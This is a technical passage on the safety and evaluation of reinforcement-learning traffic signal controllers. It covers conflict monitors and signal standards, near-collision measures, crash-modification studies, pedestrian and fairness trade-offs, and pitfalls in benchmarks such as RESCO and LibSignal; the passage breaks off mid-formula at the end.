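The conflict monitor measures voltages at the terminals where the lamp wires leave the cabinet and does not receive the model's output. It can therefore also catch electrical faults unrelated to the model, such as a load switch stuck on green.

TS 1 sets cautious voltage thresholds. A green, yellow or walk signal counts as on above 25 volts, but a red counts as on only at about 60 volts. The list of permitted pairs can be stored on a circuit board. On a blank board every pair counts as a conflict, and a technician solders in a short wire for each pair that may run together. The example board in TS 1 has eight wires, for the same eight pairs that Kwesiga and colleagues gave their network.

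A TS 1 monitor has to trigger if conflicting signals appear together for 450 milliseconds, and it then normally sets the signals flashing. It must ignore conflicts shorter than 200 milliseconds, and between those limits it may trigger or not. The monitor therefore cuts a conflict short but does not prevent it from starting. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 20 feet in 450 milliseconds.

A monitor that reacted faster would raise more false alarms from brief electrical disturbances. False alarms are disruptive because the signals keep flashing until somebody resets the monitor, even if the power has gone off and on again. Agencies balance speed against false alarms differently. A City of Winnipeg specification sets the response time to conflicts at 250 milliseconds, while California's transport department specifies 500.

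A monitor that relies on a simple timer can miss a flickering signal. EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* gives the example of a faulty load switch that turns a green on for 100 milliseconds about every 200 milliseconds. Ordinary detection in EDI's monitor typically needs a fault to last 350 milliseconds without a break, so the company added a second method that recognises repeated pulses. The manual for the *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit* also describes a check for two colours lit at once on the same channel, the group of lamps that the monitor treats as one signal.

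NEMA no longer recommends TS 1 for new designs. Its successor is TS 2, *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (NEMA, 2021). In TS 2, the conflict monitor is called a malfunction management unit and is connected to the controller by a data link. Many of these units also check that each yellow lasts long enough. The 2021 edition covers the flashing yellow arrow, a separate display for drivers who may turn left after yielding. The *Advanced Transportation Controller (ATC) Cabinet Standard* (AASHTO, ITE and NEMA, 2022), a working draft, uses the name "cabinet monitor unit" and calls the unit's response to a fault the "failed state action".

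The data link makes it possible to find mismatched settings. Econolite's *controllers eos software specification* (2021) requires the controller to compare its programming with the monitor's and display the result. A learned controller adds a third list of permitted pairs, in the model's software, which somebody also has to check against the other two.

In Europe, *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), known as EN 12675, lists the relevant faults, including conflicting greens, missing reds, signals in the wrong order and incorrect timings. After a major fault, the controller must switch to flashing yellow or turn the signals off. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, confirmed the standard in July 2024. EN 50556 specifies response times by class, and each country chooses a class.

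| Standard | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| NEMA TS 1 | Conflicting green, yellow or walk signals | Required at 450 ms, forbidden below 200 ms |
| NEMA TS 1 | No signal lit on a channel | Required at 1,000 ms, forbidden below 700 ms |
| EN 50556 (2011) | Signals that endanger traffic, as each country defines them from EN 12675 | Danger removed within 100, 150, 200, 300, 500 or 850 ms |

The European times are measured from when the dangerous signal appears until it disappears. In the slowest class, a car at 30 miles per hour could travel 37 feet in that time.

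EN 50556 also requires the safeguard to be independent of the part that failed and to stay active whenever the controller has power. Low voltage could disable the safeguard, so the 2018 edition requires the controller to shut down in an orderly way before the supply drops that far.

A fault can also stay hidden until a second one makes it dangerous. Under the 2011 edition, manufacturers should set inspection and repair intervals that keep the chance of a dangerous second failure during an interval below 1 in 100,000 a year. For a city with 1,000 intersections, that is less than one such failure a century on average. The calculation covers only equipment failures, so it doesn't measure how often a working model chooses badly.

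### Three levels of authority

The damage a bad output can do depends on how much the model controls. At the lowest level of control, the model proposes a timing plan for the controller to run later. Traffic-R1 mostly worked this way in its street trial, with experts approving each plan. If they miss a mistake, it repeats in every cycle.

If a plan with a 90-second cycle gives Oak Street 10 seconds of green, about five vehicles per lane can get through each cycle. If eight arrive, the queue in each lane grows by three vehicles per cycle, or 120 an hour. At 25 feet per vehicle, it lengthens by more than half a mile in that hour. A plan can also be dangerous more directly if it includes clearance intervals and an engineer copies them into the controller with everything else.

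A model with more authority adjusts each green within limits as traffic changes. In Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, a learned controller sets the length of each green at a simulated intersection in Kuwait, using vehicle counts from fixed road sensors. If the order of phases is fixed and none can be skipped, the limits also put a ceiling on waiting. With Shi's maximum of 45 seconds and the four-phase cycle at Main Street and Oak Street, the longest possible red is a phase's own 2.0 seconds of all-red plus the other three greens and their clearance intervals:

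2.0 + 3 × (45 + 5.2) = 152.6 seconds

Every phase gets a green, though the wait can be long. The model can still give the longest green to an empty road and the shortest to a crowded one in every cycle, so queues can grow as they do under a bad timing plan.

When the model chooses every phase, as in the simulations by Kwesiga and colleagues, there is no longer a ceiling on how long a phase can stay red. The model might never choose Oak Street, as in the CoLight example, where one waiting car counted for too little. A maximum green time alone does not solve this, because the model can keep alternating between Main Street's through and left-turn phases. The controller also needs a limit on how long each phase may stay red.

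The model can also switch too often. If it ended every green at the 10-second minimum, the intersection would spend 5.2 of every 15.2 seconds, or 34% of the time, on yellow and all-red. With 45-second greens, the share is about 10%.

A model's record at one level of control is weak evidence about its safety at another. Traffic-R1 chose every phase in simulation, but its street trial mostly tested plans that people had approved, and the traffic data does not include the bad plans that experts rejected.

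### Forbidden outputs and poor ones

The controller and monitor can block any output that breaks a rule a program or circuit can check without judging the traffic, such as a green for phases 2 and 4 together or a yellow that is too short. These checks work the same way whether a neural network, a language model or an engineer chose the timing. They don't catch timing that obeys every rule but suits the situation badly. If the model can only send requests through the controller and monitor, a conflicting green can occur only if a safety setting is wrong or the equipment fails.

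These checks do little about poor outputs. A green that sends cars into a blocked exit produces normal voltages, and so does a green for an empty street while an ambulance waits at the other one. The checks can also miss an installation error. If a technician swaps the model's inputs for Main Street and Oak Street but not its outputs, the model gives Oak Street a green whenever Main Street is crowded. No alarm goes off, because every pair of greens it requests is legal. Swapping the outputs too would cancel the error.

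Constrained reinforcement learning is meant to reduce poor decisions that a fixed rule cannot identify. The designer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of near-collisions in simulation, and trains the policy to keep its average below a limit. A low average still allows occasional bad decisions, so this method cannot replace the mask or the monitor. The results also depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. If they never run red lights, training does not teach the policy to avoid phase changes that tempt real drivers to run them.

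## Crashes, pedestrians and long waits on side streets

Minimum greens and clearance intervals protect drivers who behave as the formulas assume. On Main Street, a driver going 30 miles per hour who reacts in one second needs 141 feet to stop, and travels the same distance during the 3.2 seconds of yellow. Drivers closer than that when the yellow starts can therefore enter before the red, and the rest can stop.

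A driver who does not expect the yellow may react more slowly. With a reaction time of two seconds, stopping takes 185 feet, so a driver between 141 and 185 feet from the stop line can neither stop at the normal braking rate nor enter before the light turns red. Even when the controller follows every rule, a driver who keeps going from 185 feet away enters one second after the light turns red and is still in the intersection when Oak Street's green begins, and a driver who brakes hard instead may be hit from behind.

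### Frequent phase changes and irregular order

Every phase change can put approaching drivers in this position. At the example intersection, the phase would change about 237 times an hour with 10-second greens, compared with 72 times with 45-second greens.

More phase changes do not necessarily cause more crashes, because shorter queues leave fewer stationary cars to run into. But the effect of phase changes on crashes is probably not small. *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar, Park and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Federal Highway Administration, cites simulations in which cycle length affected the number of near-collisions more than any other timing setting.

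The order of the phases matters too, because regular drivers learn it. *GuideLight* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) states that almost every learned controller picks freely from eight phases, and warns that the resulting order can confuse drivers and cause accidents. *GPLight+* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) suggests that a driver in a through lane who cannot tell when the green will come may suddenly move into the right-turn lane. Both papers argue from what drivers expect, not from crash records. Some irregularity already exists, since actuated controllers skip phases that no vehicle or pedestrian has requested, and *HumanLight* (2023) cites Amsterdam as a city where signals shorten and skip phases.

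In simulations reported in *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022), controllers free to choose any phase generally caused more collisions than controllers with a fixed phase order. Driver confusion cannot explain the difference, because simulated drivers have no expectations about the order, but it could increase the difference on real streets.

While training a controller for an intersection in Lemgo, Germany, Müller and Sabatelli (2022) came across a particularly irritating signal sequence, which they describe in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*. After the east–west queue clears, the controller switches to all-red, which has to last more than six seconds before north–south traffic can go. During that time more cars arrive from the east and west, so the controller gives them the green again. North–south drivers see the cross traffic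 stop but still don't get a green. The sequence followed the safety rules and may have earned the highest reward. Müller and Sabatelli added it and similar sequences to the list of masked choices, which made the controller perform slightly worse.

### Measuring near-collisions

Crashes are rare at any one intersection, and ordinary simulators rarely produce them. In the simulator SUMO, for example, drivers make an emergency stop where real drivers might collide. Researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which count near-collisions.

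Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For a car closing on the one ahead, it is:

TTC = d / (v_f − v_l)

Here d is the gap between the cars, v_f is the follower's speed and v_l is the leader's speed. Suppose the light on Main Street turns yellow and the leading car has slowed to 15 miles per hour, or 22 feet per second, while the car 30 feet behind it is still travelling at 44 feet per second.

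30 / (44 − 22) = 1.4 seconds

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learned signal controllers, counts any time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds as a conflict, so this braking would count as one. With a gap of 40 feet, the time-to-collision would be 1.8 seconds and the same braking would not count.

Post-encroachment time is more useful where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the spot where the paths cross and another reaching it. If a pedestrian reaches part of a crosswalk 1.2 seconds after a right-turning car clears it, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Calculating it requires no assumption about what either would have done next. However, it can miss a pedestrian who jumps back onto the kerb and so reaches the spot much later or not at all.

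A low count of one kind of conflict is weak evidence that other kinds are rare. Al Rafi and colleagues measure only rear-end conflicts, between cars following one another, and leave out crossing and merging conflicts. A controller could score well on their measure while repeatedly creating the yellow trap.

### Safety in the reward

Du and colleagues tried several ways of building safety rules from the federal signal timing manual into a learned controller at intersections with permissive left turns. Under one rule, a permissive left turn is unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 miles per hour. In SafeLight-Act, a filter turns the left-turn signal red whenever the controller's choice breaks a rule. SafeLight-R reduces the controller's reward according to how far its preferences differ from the safe ones. SafeLight-Loss adds a similar penalty to the calculation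 that updates the network.

SUMO would have produced almost no collisions, so Du and colleagues raised the probability that drivers ignore vehicles already in the intersection. Their averages over ten runs on an artificial intersection were:

| Controller | Average delay (seconds) | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, delay only | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight-Loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight-Act | 16.57 | 0.2 |
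| SafeLight-R | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum of delay and safety rewards | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Fixed-time | 27.38 | 7.0 |

The controller trained only on delay had the shortest delays but more than three times as many collisions as fixed-time control. A version with 2.4 seconds more delay had 84% fewer collisions, and eliminating the rest added another 3.5 seconds. Even the safest version had much shorter delays than the fixed-time plan.

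The collision counts depend on how reckless Du and colleagues made the drivers, so only the comparison between controllers is informative. Most of the benefit comes from restricting permissive left turns, which an engineer can do without reinforcement learning. Main Street and Oak Street, where left turns are always protected, would gain much less. The filter also missed some conflicts. In one, a car turned left on green as an oncoming car entered on yellow. In another, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the intersection after the light turned red.

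Near-collision counts can make a worse reward than rules do, because a controller can reduce them by holding cars at red lights, where they rarely hit each other. Al Rafi and colleagues trained a reference controller directly on a score that gave near-collisions four times the weight of queues. At one intersection in Tempe, Arizona, average travel time barely changed, at 152.7 seconds compared with 151.2 for a controller trained in the usual way. At an intersection in Cologne, travel time rose from 55 to 371 seconds and the number of vehicles served fell from 1,994 to 1,001. An intersection in Hangzhou, China, also lost about half its throughput. Dividing near-collisions by the number of vehicles served would reduce the reward for stopping traffic.

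The same problem affects *Safety-Prioritized, Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Traffic Flow Optimization in a 3D City-Wide Simulation Environment* (2025), which models collisions directly in a game engine. Its controller cut both serious collisions and total distance travelled to less than a third of their previous levels. If both fell by the same proportion, the number of serious collisions per mile did not change.

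PressLight, a learned controller based on max-pressure control, was trained without any safety term, yet it scored better than fixed-time control on the safety-weighted objective in all ten networks that Al Rafi and colleagues tested, and better than max-pressure control in six. But that objective also rewards short queues, and the fixed-time plan simply gave every phase 30 seconds.

### Crash records from conventional adaptive control

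The closest evidence from real streets comes from adaptive systems that do not use reinforcement learning. Researchers usually report the effect on crashes as a crash modification factor, the number of crashes after a change divided by the number expected without it. A factor of 0.87 means 13% fewer crashes than expected.

Avelar and colleagues studied three states. Khattak and colleagues (2018) studied two commercial systems, Surtrac and InSync, in *Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology*. *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* (2020) covers intersections throughout Pennsylvania.

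| Study | All crashes | Particular types |
|---|---|---|
| Avelar and colleagues, Florida, 45 intersections | +4%, not significant | Angle crashes +24%, not significant |
| Avelar and colleagues, Texas, 25 intersections | No clear change | Rear-end crashes −44% |
| Avelar and colleagues, Virginia, 68 intersections | −13% | Fatal and severe crashes −36%, angle crashes −40% |
| Khattak and colleagues | −13% | Fatal and injury crashes −36% |
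| *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control*, Pennsylvania | Slight increase, not significant | Fewer fatal and injury crashes, not significant |

Florida, the only one of the three states where Avelar and colleagues had comparison sites (42 intersections that received adaptive control later), is also the only one that showed no sign of improvement. With a simpler statistical method, the rise in angle crashes there, where one vehicle hits the side of another, was statistically significant. In Texas and Virginia, they could only compare intersections with their own past, which makes it harder to rule out the effects of other changes in the same years. The result by Khattak and colleagues is also imprecise. *Install adaptive traffic signal control*, an entry in the CMF Clearinghouse, a federal database of crash modification factors, lists a standard error of 0.058 for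 it, so the true reduction in all crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%.

Near-collisions have also risen after an installation. Avelar and colleagues describe a video study of two intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, where conflicts became between 15.6% and 69.3% more frequent, depending on the road. They became more severe as well, by a measure that gives more weight to closer encounters:

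severity = e^(−½ (TTC / reaction time)²)

With a reaction time of one second, the car on Main Street with 1.4 seconds to collision scores about 0.4, and a car with 0.4 seconds scores 0.92. Travel times in Surrey also increased, so the system there may have been badly configured.

Conventional adaptive control probably does not make intersections much more dangerous, and it may make some safer. This is only weak evidence about learned controllers, because SCOOT moves a phase change by a few seconds at a time, while a learned controller may choose any phase every ten seconds. Conventional products also differ from each other; the Virginia intersections used InSync and the Texas ones used ACS Lite.

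Crash records from a short trial cannot show whether a learned controller changes the crash rate. The Florida intersections averaged about 15 crashes each per year, and chance alone commonly changes that count by four, or 26%. Even if engineers knew the earlier crash rate exactly, they would need a year of records from roughly 16 intersections to distinguish a 13% change from chance.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and right turns

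Many simulations leave out the people a crash would hurt most, such as pedestrians. Al Rafi and colleagues simulate only vehicles, and Alsaqabi uses identical passenger cars. Liao and colleagues make the common simplification that right turns are always permitted and leave them out of the control problem.

On a real street, permitted right turns conflict with pedestrians and cyclists. When Oak Street has a green, pedestrians cross Main Street alongside the traffic, and drivers turning right from Oak Street cut across their path. A cyclist riding straight ahead near the kerb is also at risk. Where the law allows right turns on red, drivers look left for a gap while pedestrians may be stepping out on their right. A simulation that omits these movements cannot count the near-collisions between them, whatever surrogate measure it uses. The conflict monitor does not prevent these conflicts either,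 because it allows the signals to be green together.

Learned control can also shorten the time in which people may start to cross. If the length of Oak Street's green is set in advance at 45 seconds, the controller can show the walk signal for 25 seconds and leave 20 for people to finish crossing. If the controller may end the green at any second after the minimum, the walk signal has to fit the shortest possible green, so it lasts only 7 seconds. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) describes this effect and adds that such a controller cannot give drivers advance notice of their green. A pedestrian who arrives just after the walk signal ends has to wait for the next one, even if the green lasts long enough to cross.

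The list of phases can let a controller skip pedestrians altogether. At the intersection in Lemgo, the controller can choose an east–west green with or without a pedestrian crossing. The version with pedestrians has to last at least 10 seconds. If the reward counted only vehicles, nothing in training would favor that version. A controller whose training accounts for both pedestrians and vehicles can serve both better. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a learned controller with conventional signals on a simulated street with several pedestrian crossings, at double the normal demand. The learned controller cut the average wait from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds for pedestrians and from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for vehicles.

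### Unequal waits

A controller can lower total delay by moving some of it onto people who are few in number. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour go straight on Main Street and 20 turn left from Oak Street, and an engineer compares two plans:

| | Main Street through | Oak Street left | Total delay (vehicle-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, average wait | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 12,800 |
| Plan B, average wait | 18 seconds | 90 seconds | 12,600 |

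Plan B reduces the total by 1.6% but more than doubles the wait on Oak Street. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) warn in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* that rewards based on queue length can have this effect, leaving some vehicles waiting intolerably long.

Very long waits are unsafe as well as unfair. A driver or pedestrian who has watched other directions get several greens may decide the signal is broken and cross on red. Simulated drivers normally obey red lights, so training does not penalise the controller for causing this.

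Some fairness measures would miss the problem. *FairSCOSCA* (2026), which adds fairness to SCOOT- and SCATS-type control, lists several that researchers have used, among them the 95th percentile of delay. Only 3.2% of the drivers in the example turn left from Oak Street. If everyone in a group waits equally long, the 95th percentile falls from 20 to 18 seconds and Plan B looks better. Another is Jain's index, which equals 1 when all waits are the same:

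J = (Σx)² / (n Σx²)

Here x is the average wait for a movement and n is the number of movements. The index reflects the change, falling from 0.90 under Plan A to 0.69 under Plan B.

A controller can also exploit a fairness score. Al Rafi and colleagues first measured fairness by the difference in the number of vehicles served from each approach to the intersection. In gridlock almost nobody gets through from any direction, so the difference was close to zero, and a controller that left traffic gridlocked scored better than a fair one. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting.

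### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to prevent long waits is to set a maximum, after which the controller must give the waiting movement a green. If Oak Street gets a 10-second green for one car, Main Street loses 20.4 seconds, including two clearance intervals. With one vehicle reaching Main Street every three seconds, about seven arrive during that time and wait an average of about 10 seconds each. This adds roughly 70 vehicle-seconds of delay, not counting the time the queue takes to clear.

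Serving a pedestrian delays traffic more, because the green has to last 27 seconds. Main Street then loses 37.4 seconds, during which about 12 vehicles arrive, and the total delay is around 230 vehicle-seconds. A fixed pedestrian phase in every cycle guarantees that people can cross, but it causes this delay even when nobody is waiting. A push button avoids the unnecessary delay if it works and people know to press it.

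Counting people instead of vehicles helps buses. If 14 cars on Main Street carry 21 people and a bus on Oak Street carries 40, the bus gets priority. The controller then needs a count of the people in each vehicle, which a wire loop cannot measure. Counting people also does little for somebody crossing alone, who counts as one against everyone on Main Street. In a simulated school rush hour in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), the proposed controller had the lowest average delay per person of the methods compared, but pedestrians waited 78 seconds on average, 6 seconds longer than under one of the others. In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, Mirjalili (2026) uses a similar example, with cars, a school bus, a cyclist and children on foot, to argue that a city has to decide whose time matters most before it buys such a system.

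A reward can also penalise long waits more heavily than short ones. Squaring each wait in the Oak Street example gives 272,000 for Plan A and 356,400 for Plan B, so the controller would choose Plan A. *DeCoR* (2026) uses a penalty that grows exponentially with the worst waits, calculated separately for vehicles and pedestrians. In a preliminary experiment in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), sharing waiting time more evenly between eight lanes raised the average wait by only 1.5%. Unlike a maximum wait, however, such a penalty does not guarantee that everyone is served.

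A fixed order of phases avoids surprising drivers and gives every movement a turn. Jiang and colleagues keep the order fixed and let their controller lengthen or shorten each green by 5 seconds at a time. The controller is therefore slow to respond to a sudden surge in traffic, since raising a green from 20 to 45 seconds takes five adjustments.

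## Tests against conventional and learned controllers

Most evidence that learned controllers shorten journeys comes from simulations that compare them with other controllers. The choice of comparison controller, called the baseline, can matter more than the learning method. At one simulated intersection in Cologne, the same learned controller cut average travel time by 12% compared with one conventional controller and by 81% compared with another.

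In 2022, *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* pointed out that newer methods were reported to outperform older ones but had not been cross-evaluated or tested in the field. Shared benchmarks have made simulated comparisons easier to repeat, but they have not always made them fairer.

### How a benchmark run works

A benchmark tests every controller on the same traffic. Ault and Sharon introduced RESCO, which researchers still use in 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021). RESCO takes its network and demand files from existing SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt, in Germany. The network file describes the roads, lanes and signals, and the demand file lists each vehicle's departure time and route. RESCO uses a single intersection, a corridor with several signals and a congested downtown region from each city.

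In the RESCO benchmark, a controller can observe traffic up to 200 metres away and picks one of the permitted phases every 10 seconds. If the phase changes, the first 3 of those seconds are yellow.

On an artificial grid in RESCO, deep Q-learning and MPLight settled after about 100 episodes (training runs), while FMA2C and an independent form of PPO needed about 1,400. A limit of a few hundred episodes would therefore favour deep Q-learning and MPLight, even if the other two might perform better with more training.

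Each run also needs a random seed, a number that determines the simulator's random choices, such as small differences in how drivers behave. The same seed reproduces the same run. Ault and Sharon trained each controller with five seeds and averaged the scores.

### What the scores measure

Average travel time is the mean time vehicles take to cross the simulated network. Delay is how much longer a trip takes than it would on an empty road without red lights. Waiting time is the time a vehicle spends at a standstill, which Alsaqabi defines as a speed below 0.1 metres per second. If a trip takes 60 seconds, 12 of them at a standstill, and would take 40 seconds on an empty road without red lights, the delay is 20 seconds and the waiting time is 12 seconds.

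Queue is the number of vehicles stopped at a given moment, usually averaged over the run. Throughput is the number of vehicles that complete their trips in a given period.

The choice of measure can change the size of a reported improvement. These are RESCO's results for the downtown region of Ingolstadt:

| Measure (seconds) | FMA2C | Independent deep Q-learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 226.5 | 197.2 | 13% |
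| Delay | 90.4 | 59.6 | 34% |
| Waiting time | 44.2 | 20.2 | 54% |

All three percentages describe the same runs. Travel time shows the smallest reduction because it includes the driving that no signal can shorten.

True delay is known only after a trip ends, so some software estimates it from how far vehicles' speeds fall below the limit. Mei, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *LibSignal*, a library for testing controllers in both SUMO and CityFlow, found that this estimate sometimes contradicts the other measures. At an intersection in Cologne, estimated delay was nine times as high under max-pressure control as under a deep Q-learning controller, although travel times were only 14% longer. A gap that large suggests that the two delay figures are on different scales. Mei and colleagues recommend always reporting travel time.

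### Vehicles missing from the score

Travel time can also be misleading. SUMO adds a vehicle to the network only when there is room for it, and Riehl and colleagues warn that far fewer vehicles may enter than the demand file specifies. The rest wait outside the network, so an average over completed trips leaves them out.

Suppose a demand file lists 600 vehicles on Main Street and 200 on Oak Street over an hour. The simulated part of Oak Street is so short that it holds only three vehicles. Controller A gives both streets regular greens, and trips take 60 seconds on Main Street and 80 on Oak Street. Controller B gives Oak Street a green once every three minutes. At each green, three vehicles leave and three more enter, which then wait for the next green. In an hour, 60 Oak Street vehicles complete trips of about 180 seconds, while trips on Main Street fall to 50 seconds.

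Controller A: (600 × 60 + 200 × 80) / 800 = 65 seconds

Controller B: (600 × 50 + 60 × 180) / 660 = 62 seconds

Controller B has the better score, although about 140 vehicles never entered the network. The line outside grew from 0 to 140 during the hour, so it averaged 70 vehicles, which adds 252,000 vehicle-seconds of waiting:

Controller B, all vehicles: (40,800 + 252,000) / 800 = 366 seconds

Even this figure is too low, because 140 of the trips have yet to begin.

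Throughput can reveal poor performance that average travel time misses. Mei and colleagues simulated a single intersection in SUMO, where average travel time was 235 seconds under a learned controller called MAPG and 271 seconds under a fixed-time plan. But only 655 vehicles completed their trips under MAPG, compared with 1,546 under the plan.

A simulator can also hide gridlock. By default, SUMO moves a vehicle that has been stuck too long further along its route, which may clear a jam that the controller caused. Mei and colleagues switched this feature off.

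### RESCO: independent controllers against coordinated ones

Ault and Sharon first checked that their versions of the published controllers worked. On an artificial grid like the one in the original MPLight paper, MPLight beat max-pressure control by 11%, close to the 13% that Chen and colleagues had reported. On a grid like the one in FMA2C's original test, FMA2C beat independent deep Q-learning by 44%.

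On the German road networks, both lost to independent deep Q-learning every time. The table gives average delay in seconds.

| Network | Independent deep Q-learning | Independent PPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, intersection | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, region | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, intersection | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
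| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, region | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

MPLight's shared weights suit a grid where all intersections look alike, but Ault and Sharon suspect that sharing weights made training unstable where layouts differed. The deep Q-learning controllers also had more information, including speeds and waiting times in each lane, so the result does not prove that coordination is useless. But giving MPLight the same extra inputs usually made it worse.

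Ault and Sharon kept the same training settings on every network, so some of the weaker controllers might have done better with tuning. The table also reports each controller's best training episode, which makes unstable controllers look better than they are. In the Ingolstadt region, MPLight's delay fell to 78 seconds in episode 64 but later rose to more than 200. Independent PPO has the lowest delay in the table on four of the six networks, but over the last ten episodes of training, deep Q-learning did better on all of them except the Cologne region.

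*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) takes four of its five learned baselines from RESCO and uses their default states and rewards.

### LibSignal and the Jinan and Hangzhou datasets

Many other studies use open traffic data from two Chinese cities. The most commonly used Hangzhou dataset covers a four-by-four grid of intersections, and its Jinan counterpart covers a three-by-four grid. Of 21 learned controllers that Mei and colleagues surveyed, seven used this Hangzhou grid, and four of those also used the Jinan one. Shared data makes scores easier to compare, but if dozens of teams adjust their designs to the same few hours of traffic, some designs will do well partly because they happen to suit those hours.

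Six of the seven studies simulated the Hangzhou traffic in CityFlow. Mei and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning controller for one intersection in 41 minutes using CityFlow. Training took more than eight hours in SUMO with its usual interface and about an hour with a quicker one. CityFlow leaves out some things that SUMO models, such as pedestrian signals and drivers who slow down at random.

These differences affect the scores. On the Hangzhou grid, max-pressure control beat fixed-time control by 47% in CityFlow but by only 15% in SUMO. After Mei and colleagues adjusted SUMO's settings to make the simulators more alike, the SUMO figure rose to 35%.

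The ranking can change as well. These are average travel times in seconds for three intersections in Cologne:

| Controller | CityFlow | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| MPLight | 52.9 | 96.1 |
| PressLight | 53.4 | 77.1 |
| Max-pressure | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 69.6 | 60.2 |

In tests by Mei and colleagues, MPLight performed best in the CityFlow simulator, but max-pressure control, a conventional method, beat every learned controller in SUMO. These results contradict their conclusion that deep Q-learning and related methods outperform conventional ones "all the time". They also stopped training after 200 rounds, which was too early for some of the slower methods.

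### How much the baseline matters

LibSignal has two versions of fixed-time control, one with 10-second greens and one with 30-second greens. At the single Cologne intersection in SUMO, deep Q-learning had an average travel time of 50.0 seconds. Its advantage depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Average travel time (seconds) | Reduction with deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, 10-second greens | 257.4 | 81% |
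| Fixed-time, 30-second greens | 109.2 | 54% |
| Max-pressure | 56.9 | 12% |

Neither fixed-time version is a proper timing plan, because an engineer would set each green according to the traffic it serves. The 30-second version is also not always the better of the two. On an artificial grid of 16 intersections, travel times were 292 seconds with 30-second greens and 195 seconds with 10-second greens.

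Some researchers acknowledge that their baseline is weak. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* uses a fixed-time plan that ignores demand, and calls it a "reference floor" rather than a competitor. Beating such a plan shows that a controller responds to traffic, but an actuated controller does that too.

### A comparison with SCOOT

SCOOT and SCATS rarely appear in these tests because they are commercial products whose code is not public. Riehl and colleagues provide a controller inspired by them, but outperforming it is only weak evidence that a controller would outperform SCOOT or SCATS.

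Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Model-based Deep Q-Learning Algorithm for Traffic Signal Timing Control*, had data from a working SCOOT installation in Suzhou, China, where cameras that read number plates recorded travel times. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Q learning-based traffic signal control algorithms*, published the work as a journal article. They report that the learned controller was 3.9% better than SCOOT and 22% better than a time-of-day plan from Synchro, a program for calculating signal timings. The average delays, in seconds, were:

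| Traffic | Time-of-day plan | SCOOT | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 176.3 | 150.3 | 144.5 |
| Southbound left | 58.6 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| Southbound through and right | 53.3 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| Northbound left | 92.3 | 84.4 | 88.4 |
| Northbound through and right | 101.2 | 102.9 | 78.9 |
| Eastbound through | 351.1 | 377.6 | 310.1 |
| Westbound through | 200.1 | 214.8 | 188.2 |

The two percentages are not directly comparable because the 3.9% is a share of SCOOT's delay and the 22% is a share of the learned controller's delay. The second reduction is 18% of the plan's delay. SCOOT alone achieved 26 of the 32 seconds saved, so a city that already has SCOOT would gain far less than the 22% suggests.

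Even the 3.9% is uncertain. SCOOT's delays were measured on the street, but a neural network apparently predicted the learned controller's. The average R² between the network's predictions and the observed delays was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. An error of a few percent in the predictions could eliminate the learned controller's 5.9-second advantage.

Compared with SCOOT, the learned controller shortened delays for three of the six groups of traffic and lengthened them for the other three, which the average does not show. Eastbound drivers had the largest reduction but were still delayed by more than five minutes each.

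Wang and colleagues call the improvement over conventional adaptive control marginal. They attribute this partly to heavy congestion and partly to restrictions on the controller, which worked with incomplete data and could only change how the cycle was divided into greens. A less restricted controller might have performed better. However, SCOOT also coordinates neighbouring intersections, and a test at one intersection does not measure that benefit.

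### Actuated and max-pressure baselines in 2026

Riehl and colleagues leave actuated control out of their collection because they regard it as a variant of local feedback control that pressure-based rules already cover. That may be reasonable for research on algorithms, but a city with actuated signals needs to know whether a learned controller would outperform them. Kwesiga and colleagues chose actuated control as their baseline.

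Alsaqabi compared a learned controller, trained with PPO, with fixed-time and actuated control at a simulated intersection in Kuwait. Average delay was 50.7 seconds with the fixed-time plan, 41.5 with the actuated controller and 27.2 with PPO, 34% less than with actuated control. All three handled about 36,225 vehicles over 24 hours, so PPO's lower delay did not come from serving fewer vehicles. Five runs with different seeds gave almost identical results.

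However, the actuated baseline works differently from the actuated controllers that cities use. It sets the length of each green from the number of vehicles Q queuing for it:

green = 15 + min(Q / 50, 1) × 45

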